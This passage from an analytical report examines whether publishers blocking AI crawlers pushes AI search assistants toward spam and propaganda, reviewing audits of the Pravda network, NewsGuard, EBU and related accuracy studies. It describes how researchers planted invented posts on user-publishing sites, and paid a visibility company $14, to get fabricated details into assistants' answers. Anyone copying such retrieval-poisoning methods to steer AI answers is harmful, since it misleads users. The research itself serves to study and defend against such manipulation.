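A study that counts every lost newspaper citation as harm will exaggerate the damage. When the BBC was missing from ChatGPT, for example, other established newsrooms mostly took its place.

The type of site is only a rough guide to quality. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about three international conflicts. In FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), Wikipedia was the most cited source and came up for 80% of the questions. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly used pro-Kremlin sites as sources, although Wikipedia is often a good substitute for a newspaper. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes ChatGPT citing an article from the Russian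 state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. Readers could not tell from the website's name that the article came from RT.

### Sites where anyone can post

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI search relies on sites where ordinary people can publish. In March 2026 the researchers put 120 questions about products, technology, news and opinions to ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese assistants. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites.

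The 20 most cited sites accounted for 20.5% of citations in DeepSeek and 70.8% in Wenxin, which belongs to the Chinese search company Baidu. Among each service's ten most cited sites, an average of 8.2 accepted posts from ordinary users. Reddit ranked first in both Grok and Google's AI search, and YouTube ranked first in Perplexity. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 of the sites, and met low or medium barriers to doing both at 15 of them.

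These figures don't show that most citations lead to posts by unknown users. A newspaper may have a YouTube channel, and Liu and colleagues classified whole sites, not the individual pages that the services cited.

The figures also don't show that opt-outs pushed the services toward open sites. In some cases, ownership better explains which sites a service cited. Baidu's Wenxin took 24.4% of its citations from sites that Baidu owns, nearly 14 times the share those sites received from the other services. Opt-outs can also block an assistant from open sites, as Facebook's and TikTok's did with Gemini.

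### What happened to planted posts

Liu and colleagues tested whether new posts on these sites would reach AI answers by publishing articles with invented details they could recognise later. One set described a made-up concept, another described a made-up product, and a third took a position on a subject people already discussed online. The researchers queried all ten services every day for a week.

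| Subject of the posts | Services that cited a post | Answers citing a post | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Existing debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The table counts a service's answers only from the day it first cited one of the posts, so it leaves out services that never did. Across all 1,004 answers from that week, 17.5% cited a post and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. For the invented concept, Perplexity cited a post in 37% of its answers after the first citation but never repeated a planted detail. ChatGPT cited one in 35% and repeated a detail in 10%. A citation to a planted page therefore doesn't always mean the page changed the answer.

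The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including foods, places and shops. Nine of the ten produced at least one citation or repeated detail. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post.

An invented concept is a complete data void, because no reliable page about it has ever existed. The high success rates therefore show how planted pages perform without competition, and publisher opt-outs played no part in them. The weaker results for the existing debate are more relevant to opt-outs. If planted posts did worse there because they had to compete with other pages, opt-outs that removed those pages would help the planted posts. But the questions also asked for different things on each subject, and Liu and colleagues caution that they can't isolate the cause.

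Where posts appeared mattered more than how many there were. In all five matched comparisons, an article on a site the services often cited appeared in answers before a similar article on a site they rarely or never cited. In the best case, a rarely cited site needed 20 posts to get any result. On a self-hosted site with no history, 40 posts earned no citation within a week. It is mildly reassuring that new spam sites can't count on filling a newspaper's place just by publishing a lot. But a week is a short test, and an old site with an established audience might do better.

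Citations rose with the number of articles posted on a single popular site, from 24 for one article to 128 for 20. But the articles were about a different invented subject at each count, so differences between the subjects could explain some of the increase.

The researchers deleted the original posts after 11 days, but some services kept citing them until the test ended on day 15.

### A single purchase from a visibility company

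Companies already sell services, known as generative engine optimisation (GEO), that try to get a client's material into AI answers. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 such companies worldwide. Liu and colleagues surveyed 13, whose advertised starting prices in the English-language market ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month. These companies mostly offered monitoring and writing. Some also offered to place material on other sites, though Liu and colleagues give the number as three in one part of the paper and six in another.

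The researchers paid one company $14 to promote an invented scientific technique. Within 28 minutes, the company had published 13 posts on five Chinese sites. An hour later Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, cited one of the posts and repeated the invented details. None of the ten services had produced those details before the purchase.

This proves that a cheap purchase can put false information into an AI answer, but one purchase can't show how often such services succeed. Again, nobody else had written about the subject. A company promoting a real brand of eggs would have to compete with shops, reviewers and newspapers, and the experiment doesn't show how much easier that would be if the newspapers had opted out.

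### Machine-written pages

Liu and colleagues drafted their planted articles with ChatGPT and then edited them by hand, so AI search services do cite largely machine-written text. The study had no human-written articles for comparison. Grossman and colleagues point to several earlier experiments in which AI retrieval systems favoured AI-generated text, but those systems chose from a small, fixed set of documents instead of the whole web.

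Machine-written text isn't always spam. An agriculture ministry could use a model to draft an accurate bulletin, and a person could write a page full of errors to sell advertising. Researchers measuring spam therefore have to check whether a page has a real source for its facts, as well as who or what wrote it.

None of the citation studies described so far counts how many cited pages are machine-written spam. The claim that such pages are replacing newspapers is plausible, since spam sites rarely have a reason to opt out, but it has not yet been measured. A useful measure would compare the share of spam among citations for questions whose best sources have opted out with the share for similar questions whose best sources have not.

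### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers have studied propaganda much more closely than commercial spam, and most of the debate is about Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites aimed at readers in more than 80 countries. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network collects articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing its own. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

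One side believes that Pravda deliberately seeds AI systems with propaganda. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) describes NewsGuard's test of ten leading chatbots. According to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Pravda had spread and asked each chatbot about every story with an innocent, a leading and a malicious prompt. Of the 450 answers, about 34% repeated the false story, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither.

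There is some evidence that Russian propaganda is meant to influence AI systems. John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes leaked Russian plans to shape what AI systems will later "know" about the war in Ukraine.

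Pravda also makes itself easy to crawl. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that its English-language site leaves its robots.txt open to crawlers and provides a full list of its pages. The number of those pages in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. This is a tiny share of the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release, and it is relevant to what future models learn in training, not to what assistants find when they search.

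Other researchers think chatbots cite Pravda mainly when they can find nothing better. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions and not publishing the full list. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each from several accounts in Britain and Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, though results differed clearly by type of question.

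| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that major media had covered | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's test | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

A typical narrow question was whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Reliable outlets had no reason to write about this, so a search turns up Pravda's story. Even then, only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the others called the claim unverified or associated it with disinformation, though about a third presented Pravda as one side in conflicting reports.

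The results also depend heavily on one product, Copilot, which gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda. ChatGPT and Gemini gave none. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, so most of those 21 answers did not cite Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues explain in their appendix that each chatbot determined whether to search the web, and that some of these errors may have come from the model's training or from other sites.

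Opt-outs are unlikely to have caused the Pravda citations. Copilot cited Pravda much more often than ChatGPT did, even though far more publishers refuse ChatGPT. Copilot relies on Bing, and hardly any publishers refuse Bing's crawler in robots.txt. If refusals drove assistants to Pravda, Copilot should have been among the least affected. Some publishers may have restricted Copilot with tags inside their pages, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

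Many reputable news sites were already refusing AI crawlers by April 2025, but the zero for well-known claims suggests that enough reliable pages remained for questions such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The study included only three questions of this type, so it can't rule out occasional failures.

The two explanations are compatible, as Riddle argues in an article on the two audits. An invented story starts out as a data void because only its inventor has written about it. Lawfare describes cases in which propagandists spread a story across so many fringe sites that chatbots picked it up. Alyukov and colleagues object that Pravda doesn't seem to target gaps, since it copies everything, whether or not Western media have covered it. But a network that republishes millions of articles will fill many gaps even without targeting them. There is fairly strong evidence that Russian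 propagandists want to influence AI systems, but much weaker evidence that they succeed on subjects with good coverage.

### Wider audits of state media

Three later audits looked beyond Pravda. Maristany de las Casas, of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. FDD covered Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan. The British think tank Demos tested five models on stories from a fake human rights group set up by the founder of the Wagner mercenary company (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). The table compares these audits with the two above.

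| Audit | Size | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 450 answers | Repeated a false Pravda story | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 answers | Cited a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 300 answers | Cited any Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| FDD, October to November 2025 | About 180 questions to each of three assistants | Cited any "state-aligned" outlet | 57% |
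| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 answers | Treated the group's claims as legitimate or endorsed them | 16.6% |

These percentages can't be compared directly because each audit counted something different. FDD's figure is the highest partly because it classes Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, as state-aligned, and Al Jazeera came up for 52% of FDD's questions. The figure would be much lower if Al Jazeera were considered a legitimate news source. FDD's list also includes Singapore's Channel News Asia.

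How often assistants cite Russian state sources also depends on how the question is worded. Maristany de las Casas found these sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to slanted ones and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. The 11% figure is the most useful for judging ordinary use. Only two links in the 300 answers led to Pravda.

Demos tested chatbots with extreme stories, including a claim that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products. About half the answers rejected the claims, but another 30.9% discussed the subject without warning that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model through the developer interface. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about one time in six, but disputes that this proves Russia rigged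 the websites for AI.

Miller, who led the Demos research, reports that 98% of the group's audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. This is limited evidence that the openness was deliberate, because most misinformation sites bar no AI crawler in robots.txt, and a propagandist who had never thought about AI would probably have open pages too.

Of the five, only FDD blames opt-outs directly. It argues that assistants cite state media because Western newspapers block AI crawlers or charge for access, while state outlets are free to read. It supports this with BuzzStream's 71% figure for retrieval blocking, but that figure counts a retired crawler. FDD didn't check which newspapers had covered each question or whether the assistants could open their articles.

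When FDD asked for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, Claude cited Pravda, but no Pravda page appeared in the first 100 results of an ordinary Google search. ChatGPT cited Al Mayadeen, a Lebanese outlet aligned with Hezbollah, for three questions, and that outlet was also absent from Google's first 100 results. With that many other results, at least one reliable outlet had probably covered each subject. The assistants may have been blocked from the reliable pages, or their search tools may have ranked those pages too low. FDD reports that Claude searches with Brave, not Google, so the rankings could well differ.

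FDD also repeated its test through the companies' developer interfaces and got far fewer state-aligned sources. Pravda appeared at about a fifth of its earlier rate, and Al Jazeera appeared for 45% of the Gaza questions, down from 70%. Publishers generally refuse a company's crawlers rather than a particular interface, so opt-outs probably don't explain this drop.

### Telling one kind of gap from another

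These studies all show that assistants sometimes cite poor pages, but none shows that opt-outs were the reason. To find out, a researcher needs to know what other pages existed when the assistant answered and whether the assistant could have used them.

| Reliable page on the question | Assistant's access to it | Likely reason for the poor citation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | Nobody had written one |
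| At least one | The publisher had refused the assistant | The opt-out may be responsible |
| At least one | Readers had to pay, but the publisher had not refused AI crawlers | A paywall may be responsible |
| At least one | Open | The assistant missed it or ranked it too low |

Ordinary Google results are a good place to find the missing pages, because few publishers refuse Googlebot. Library news databases can supply articles that Google ranks low. The researcher has to check that each page existed before the assistant answered, since fact-checkers often write about a false story only after it has spread. Archived copies of robots.txt can show whether the publisher had refused that assistant's search crawler at the time, but they don't record blocks at the server. If a reliable copy was open on another site, the opt-out isn't a sufficient explanation.

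The last step is to give the assistant the missing article and ask again. If it stops citing the poor page, the lack of access probably mattered. If it still cites the poor page, giving it access to the newspaper's site might not have helped.

Suppose a researcher collects 100 answers that cite spam or propaganda. In 60 cases, no reliable page existed. In 25, the assistant could have opened a reliable page but didn't. In the other 15, every reliable page belonged to a publisher that had opted out. When the researcher gives the assistant the missing article, the poor citation disappears in ten of those 15 cases. Opt-outs would then explain ten of the 100 cases, though someone who counted only the poor citations might blame opt-outs for all 100. These numbers are invented, but any real audit could collect actual figures by adding these checks.

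The question about laboratories in Armenia probably belongs in the first row of the table, and the one about casualty figures in one of the others. Some cases are harder to place. Decode39's *Claude’s propaganda blind spot* reports that Claude repeated false pro-Kremlin claims 15% of the time in a NewsGuard test from late April 2026. One claim was that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally. The story came from a fake video with the magazine's logo. NewsGuard found that Claude cited a Pravda page and apparently never searched *Le Point*'s own site.

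*Le Point* never reported the story, and magazines don't usually publish notices saying what they haven't reported, so it had no article for Claude to find. But finding nothing in a search of its site would have been a warning that the story was fake. If a publisher denies an assistant access, the assistant loses this check as well as the articles, and a researcher who looks only for missing pages would overlook that loss.

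## Whether answers become less accurate

An answer about egg prices can go wrong in three ways. The assistant may repeat a false price from an advertising site, which is a source error. It may misreport a source, for example by saying prices rose 12% in a month when a newspaper reported 12% in a year. Or it may give the right price with a weak citation, such as a link to a forum post or to a page that doesn't mention eggs.

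Only source errors result directly from worse sources. If newspapers opt out and a careless site replaces them, the assistant may repeat a false price from that site. An assistant can misreport any source, however good. A weak citation makes an answer harder to check but doesn't make it false. Most published error rates for AI assistants combine at least two of these faults, so a high rate doesn't show that the sources were bad, let alone that opt-outs made them bad.

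### Audits built on false claims

NewsGuard runs the longest series of accuracy tests. Its staff choose false claims from the company's catalogue, put them to the leading chatbots, and record whether each answer repeats the claim, debunks it or declines to respond. In August 2025 they tested each claim with three prompts, one neutral, one leading and one malicious, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025).

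The table combines figures from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Except for July 2025, each debunking rate is the percentage left after subtracting the rates for the other types of answer.

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
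| June 2025 | 40% combined with non-answers | See left | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | More than 28% | Not given | Not given |

The rate at which chatbots gave false information nearly doubled in the year to August 2025, according to NewsGuard. The debunking rate also rose, from 51% to 65%, because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Among the answers they gave, the false share rose from 26% to 35%. In July, NewsGuard had defined its "fail rate" as false claims plus non-answers. By that definition, the rate fell from 49% to 35% over the year, although NewsGuard announced in a press release (NewsGuard, 2025) that the "average fail rate doubles".

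The fail rate also varies a lot from month to month. It was 40% in June 2025, 25% in July and 35% in August, and publishers' opt-outs are very unlikely to have changed enough over one summer to cause that. The January 2026 audit used only ten claims, so replacing one easy claim with a hard one could change the fail rate by up to ten points. The drop from 35% to about 28% may therefore not be a real improvement. NewsGuard repeated the audit in May 2026 with 11 chatbots and ten claims, but its public summary does not include an overall fail rate.

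NewsGuard blames the 2025 rise in false claims on web search, which exposed chatbots to propaganda and content farms. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that web access made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts. In 2024, Brewster and colleagues argued that publishers' blocking "helps explain why chatbots so often spread false claims".

The results for individual products don't fit that explanation well. Euronews (2025) reports that in August 2025 Claude repeated false claims in 10% of answers, Gemini in 17%, Copilot in about 35%, ChatGPT in 40% and Perplexity in 46%. Hardly any publishers refuse Bing's crawler, which supplies Copilot, yet Copilot repeated false claims about twice as often as Gemini. The biggest British and American news sites refused Google-Extended and OpenAI's search crawler at similar rates in 2025, but Gemini did much better than ChatGPT.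 However, the samples are small. The percentages are consistent with about 30 answers per chatbot, so Claude's 10% may be only three answers.

Perplexity fits the opt-out explanation better. It repeated none of the false claims in August 2024, and the share of reputable sites disallowing its crawler more than doubled the following winter. But Perplexity also kept citing publishers that had opted out, such as the BBC, and NewsGuard offered no explanation for the decline in Perplexity's accuracy beyond complaints from Reddit users.

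These percentages don't measure how often chatbots are wrong about ordinary questions, because NewsGuard tests them on claims it already knows are false and circulating. The malicious prompts are written as if by someone trying to spread the claim, so they mostly test whether a chatbot will help that person, which has little to do with the quality of its sources. NewsGuard also licenses its data, so it benefits when AI products seem to need it.

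### A comparison with ordinary search

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a more informative test, which the broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, a neutral one ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). Six chatbots answered all 30. NPR's staff then checked each answer against NewsGuard's fact-checks by asking three things:

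- Did the answer open with an accurate yes or no, or challenge the false premise?
- Did it accurately analyse the premise or its sources at any point?
- Did it reach the right conclusion?

An answer with three yeses counted as a debunk, one with three noes as a complete failure, and any other as "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI presented the fake *Le Point* report as real and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR didn't count answers like this as debunks.

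NPR also ran the questions through four search engines and counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. One good link was enough to pass, whether or not anyone would have clicked on it. Even by this lenient standard, the search engines failed to challenge a story more often than the chatbots did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, while Bing's summaries failed to debunk most, though they appeared for fewer than half of the 30 questions.

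NPR found that chatbots and search engines cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates. The chatbots' advantage therefore probably came more from how they handled the pages than from having better ones. For example, ChatGPT's answer included a warning that the signature count for a petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media.

Claude's results suggest the opposite. State-aligned sources appeared more often in its answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Those sources may have misled it. Alternatively, obscure stories may be harder to check and also have more state media coverage, in which case their obscurity would explain both the sources and the errors.

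Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative. That's a reasonable objection to treating the results as a general error rate, but it matters less here, because opt-outs should harm accuracy most on rare questions that few good pages answer.

### Errors in ordinary news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest test of how AI assistants answer everyday news questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions in May and June 2025. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

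The study found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by accuracy problems (20%) and missing context (14%), and many answers had more than one. So the widely quoted 45% is more than twice the share of answers with a significant accuracy problem.

Many of the broadcasters normally block AI crawlers but lifted the blocks for the test. The broadcasters also began each prompt by asking the assistant to use their content where possible. The 20% therefore roughly reflects how assistants performed when reputable sources were open to them. It could be a little high if the blocks were lifted too late for search indexes to update.

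The appendix gives counts for each assistant, which can be used to separate the faults further. The accuracy column below leaves out direct quotes, which the journalists rated separately.

| Assistant | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy | Share of those inaccurate answers that misreported the broadcaster's own content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24% | 20% | 45% |
| Copilot | 15% | 18% | 62% |
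| Gemini | 72% | 14% | 71% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 16% | 75% |

Of the four assistants, Gemini had by far the most sourcing issues but the fewest factual inaccuracies. It gave no direct link to any source in 42% of its answers, so readers couldn't check those answers. Judging accuracy by the quality of citations would rank Gemini last instead of first.

The last column matters more for opt-outs. Across all four assistants, 464 answers had a significant factual inaccuracy, and in 288 of them (62%) the assistant had misreported content from the broadcaster it named as its source. In one, ChatGPT claimed that Merseyside Police reopened a murder investigation after a man was exonerated. More access to reputable pages wouldn't have prevented this error, because the BBC article it cited said the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way.

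The 62% is probably higher than it would be in normal use, because the prompts steered the assistants toward these broadcasters. Gemini also often credited a broadcaster with a claim without linking to anything. The other 176 answers include mistakes from the model's memory and misreadings of other outlets, so they aren't all source errors. The EBU didn't sort them by the quality of the source.

Some source errors came from good publishers' outdated pages. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. An opt-out could cause more mistakes like this if an assistant keeps using an old copy of a page after the publisher refuses new visits.

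The broadcasters also found assistants citing poor sources even when good ones were open to them. When asked why Volodymyr Zelensky doesn't wear suits, ChatGPT and Copilot both used a Czech site that Czech military intelligence had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. Radio-Canada found that 58% of ChatGPT's 108 citations were to Wikipedia. The EBU suggests this may be because Radio-Canada's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. If so, a publisher's lawsuit can change an assistant's sources even while the publisher has lifted its crawler blocks.

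#### Changes since the first test

The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, so the EBU could compare BBC answers from the two rounds. The share with any significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, a drop too large to be chance. The drop in significant accuracy issues, from 31% to 25%, could be chance. The second round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which assistants handle worst, so easier questions may explain part of the improvement.

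In 2025 the EBU said it was "seeking options for continuing the research on a rolling basis" (EBU (2025)). In July 2026 it was still quoting the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures are for models that are now well over a year old.

The assistants declined to answer 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. In NewsGuard's tests, non-answers fell from 31% to zero over a similar period. An assistant that loses a good source can avoid misleading anyone by declining to answer, but by 2025 assistants had become much less likely to do so.

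Even so, people who use assistants may not end up worse informed than people who search. The UK's AI Security Institute had volunteers research political issues with either a chatbot or an internet search. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent. The study covered four issues in one country during one election, and it didn't vary which publishers the chatbots could read.

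### Checking claims against the cited pages

Xu and colleagues measured misreporting in Google's AI Overviews on a much larger scale. They split the overviews they collected in spring 2026 into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages cited for it. The cited pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims. They contradicted or conflicted with 4.1%, and the other 7.0% didn't appear in any text the researchers could retrieve.

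A claim can be true without appearing on the cited page, and a claim that matches its source is false if the source is wrong, so the 11% is not the share of claims that are false. Google told NPR that overviews sometimes combine several pages and draw on related searches that the user didn't make, which could account for some of the missing support. The 4.1% is the better estimate of misreporting.

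Xu and colleagues also found that Google's AI Overviews misreported good sources about as often as weaker ones. If reputable newspapers opt out, the rate of misreporting should therefore stay about the same, and any loss of accuracy would have to come from errors on the pages cited in their place. This may not hold for very poor pages, since AI Overviews cited few of them.

Other tests of citations give much higher failure rates. Xu and colleagues mention a 2025 evaluation of several web-connected models in which the cited sources failed to fully support 50% to 90% of statements. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports that the chatbots in the Tow Center's test answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly, from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. But that test asked chatbots to identify an article from an excerpt, and a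 chatbot that gets the headline and date wrong could still give a true account of the news.

### Changing which documents a model can read

The with-and-without test described earlier would directly measure any loss of accuracy if researchers also counted the factual errors in each set of answers. None of the studies described so far isolates the effect of opt-outs in this way.

The EBU's broadcasters removed their blocks, collected the assistants' answers, and then restored the blocks. If they had also asked the same questions while the blocks were in place, they could have compared the two sets of answers. Any publisher that plans to lift or impose a block could make this comparison with little extra work.

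Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about false claims and fake images before and after it published articles on them. Multiple models gave misinformation both times. Publishing a reliable page evidently doesn't guarantee a correct answer, perhaps because the assistant's search misses the page or the model gives it too little weight. Some answers that are wrong after a publisher opts out would therefore have been wrong anyway.

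Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study that tested chatbots on claims checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The chatbots struggled to check the claims even though NewsGuard scored nearly 99% of the sources they cited as generally credible. They could do better when the researchers gave them curated evidence. A model can therefore have only credible sources and still lack the page that answers the question.

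That result weakens the idea that inaccurate answers mainly come from disreputable sites. But it also means that when an opt-out removes the only page with the answer, accuracy can fall even if another reputable site replaces it. PolitiFact was the most cited source in the study, so its opt-out would presumably have reduced accuracy there more than the loss of several large newspapers.

The result that comes closest to testing data voids is from a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, reported by NPR. Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The harm from opt-outs should follow the same pattern. But reliable pages can also be scarce because nobody has written any, and those subjects may be harder for other reasons.

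A chatbot can sometimes answer accurately from one good page. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories that only a Turkish source had debunked. The chatbot found that page and used it. If the publisher had blocked the chatbot, the answer might well have been wrong.

#### When sources conflict

There is less evidence about what a model does when a good page and a bad one disagree. In 2025, journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle complained that assistants treated all sources as equally reliable. A year later, NPR saw ChatGPT question the origin of a claim. Neither observation shows how a model weighs two conflicting documents, because nobody controlled everything the model read.

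A controlled test would keep the question fixed and change only the documents:

| Documents given to the model | What the error rate would show |
|---|---|
| Reputable pages only | How often the model misreports a correct source |
| Poor pages only | How often it repeats a false claim when it has nothing better |
| One reputable page and several poor ones | Whether a single good source prevails when outnumbered |
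| None | What the model can answer from its training |

Comparing reputable pages with poor ones would show how much losing every good source reduces accuracy. Comparing the mixed set with the poor pages would show how much accuracy depends on the last reputable publisher that hasn't opted out. The facts should be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise the model may answer correctly from memory regardless of what it reads.

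*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) offers a good way to pick the questions. The researchers took 100 claims from fact-checking articles on five topics, balancing older, well-documented claims with newer ones that had less coverage. They reworded the claims so that a search would be less likely to return the article each one came from. They also wrote requests from the viewpoints of both a "fact-checker" and a "claim believer", since the way people ask affects the sources they get.

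### Models trained without opted-out pages

One 2025 experiment, cited by Peyronnet, did remove the pages of publishers that had opted out, but from training data. It found that models' general knowledge didn't suffer, but that they performed worse in specialised fields when major publishers were missing.

The likely reason is repetition. Thousands of open pages explain that bird flu kills hens, so a model will learn it without any particular newspaper. A finding about how one strain of the virus spreads between farms may appear in only a few journals. Search has a similar divide between well-covered subjects and data voids, but there are several reasons not to conclude that opt-outs barely affect grounded answers outside specialist fields.

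A test of the general knowledge a model learned in training doesn't cover today's news. Even an ordinary subject can be a data void for its first few hours, while only a few outlets have reported on it.

Repetition also has more influence in training than in search. A model learns from all its training pages together, so a handful of bad ones may not matter if thousands of good ones agree. When it searches, it might read eight pages, and one bad page can change the answer. One good page can also be enough for it to answer correctly, even if the page would be too rare for the model to learn much from it in training.

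In IPTC's count, nearly twice as many publishers refuse OpenAI's training crawler as refuse its search crawler. Removing every publisher that refuses training would therefore exaggerate what ChatGPT's search has lost.

Training opt-outs could still make grounded answers worse in another way. According to NPR, Wack and other researchers found that models may handle false claims much better when their training data includes fact-checking articles. What a model learned in training probably helps it recognise a false page. If fact-checkers and medical journals opt out of training, an assistant that can still search and cite their sites might be misled more often, and citation counts would not show this.

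### A rough estimate of the harm

Without a direct experiment, the best available approach is to calculate how large the effect could plausibly be. If each claim in an answer comes from one source, then:

extra wrong claims = rise in the share of poor sources × (error rate of poor sources − error rate of the sources they replace)

On Grossman, Smith and colleagues' political questions, Gemini's share of medium- and low-credibility sources was 4.4 percentage points higher than ordinary search's, and we can use that figure for the rise in poor sources. No study described here measures the difference in error rates, so we have to assume it. Suppose that about 40% of the claims an assistant takes from poor sources are wrong, compared with about 10% from the sources they replace, a gap of 30 points. The assistant would then make 0.044 × 0.30, or about 1.3 more wrong claims per 100.

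The calculation depends on these assumptions:

- **Opt-outs cause the whole 4.4-point rise.** This is probably too high. Subtracting the gap between AI Overviews and ordinary search left 3.6 points.
- **Each source supplies an equal share of the claims.** Nobody has measured this.
- **The gap in error rates is 30 points.** This is invented. Most of the extra sources in Gemini were of medium credibility, so the real gap could be much smaller.
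- **The assistant misreports good and poor sources equally often.** Xu and colleagues' results support this for AI Overviews.
- **The assistant repeats every error it finds.** This is the worst case, since a model may notice a suspicious claim and leave it out.

Changing the inputs shows which of them matter most.

| Case | Rise in poor sources | Assumed gap in error rates | Extra wrong claims per 100 |
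|---|---|---|---|
| Low-credibility sources only | 0.4 points | 50 points | 0.2 |
| Medium and low credibility, small gap | 4.4 points | 10 points | 0.4 |
| Medium and low credibility, main example | 4.4 points | 30 points | 1.3 |
| Every poor source wrong, every replaced source right | 4.4 points | 100 points | 4.4 |
| Questions with one good source, which opts out 45% of the time | 45 points | 30 points | 13.5 |

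The 4.4 figure is an upper limit for questions like those in Grossman and colleagues' test if the measured rise is correct, which is uncertain because only about half of the sources had credibility ratings. The last case assumes that a poor page always replaces the missing one, and uses the share of reputable sites that disallowed ChatGPT-User in May 2025. If it instead used IPTC's count, in which 20% of publishers now refuse OpenAI's search crawler, the result would be 6 per 100.

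All of these figures are lower if assistants don't repeat every error. In Liu, Hong and colleagues' test with planted posts, answers about an invented concept repeated a planted detail about half as often as they cited a planted post. For answers about an existing debate, the ratio was about a fifth. Applying these ratios would lower the figure in the main example from 1.3 to between about 0.25 and 0.7.

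The existing audits include too few answers to detect an effect this small. If opt-outs raised the share of answers with a serious error from 20% to 21.3%, a researcher would need roughly 15,000 independent answers with the publishers' pages and another 15,000 without them to detect the change reliably. That total is over ten times the number the EBU's journalists rated. For questions with only one good source, where the error rate might rise from 20% to 33.5%, about 165 answers under each condition would be enough.

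## Ways to get reliable sources back into answers

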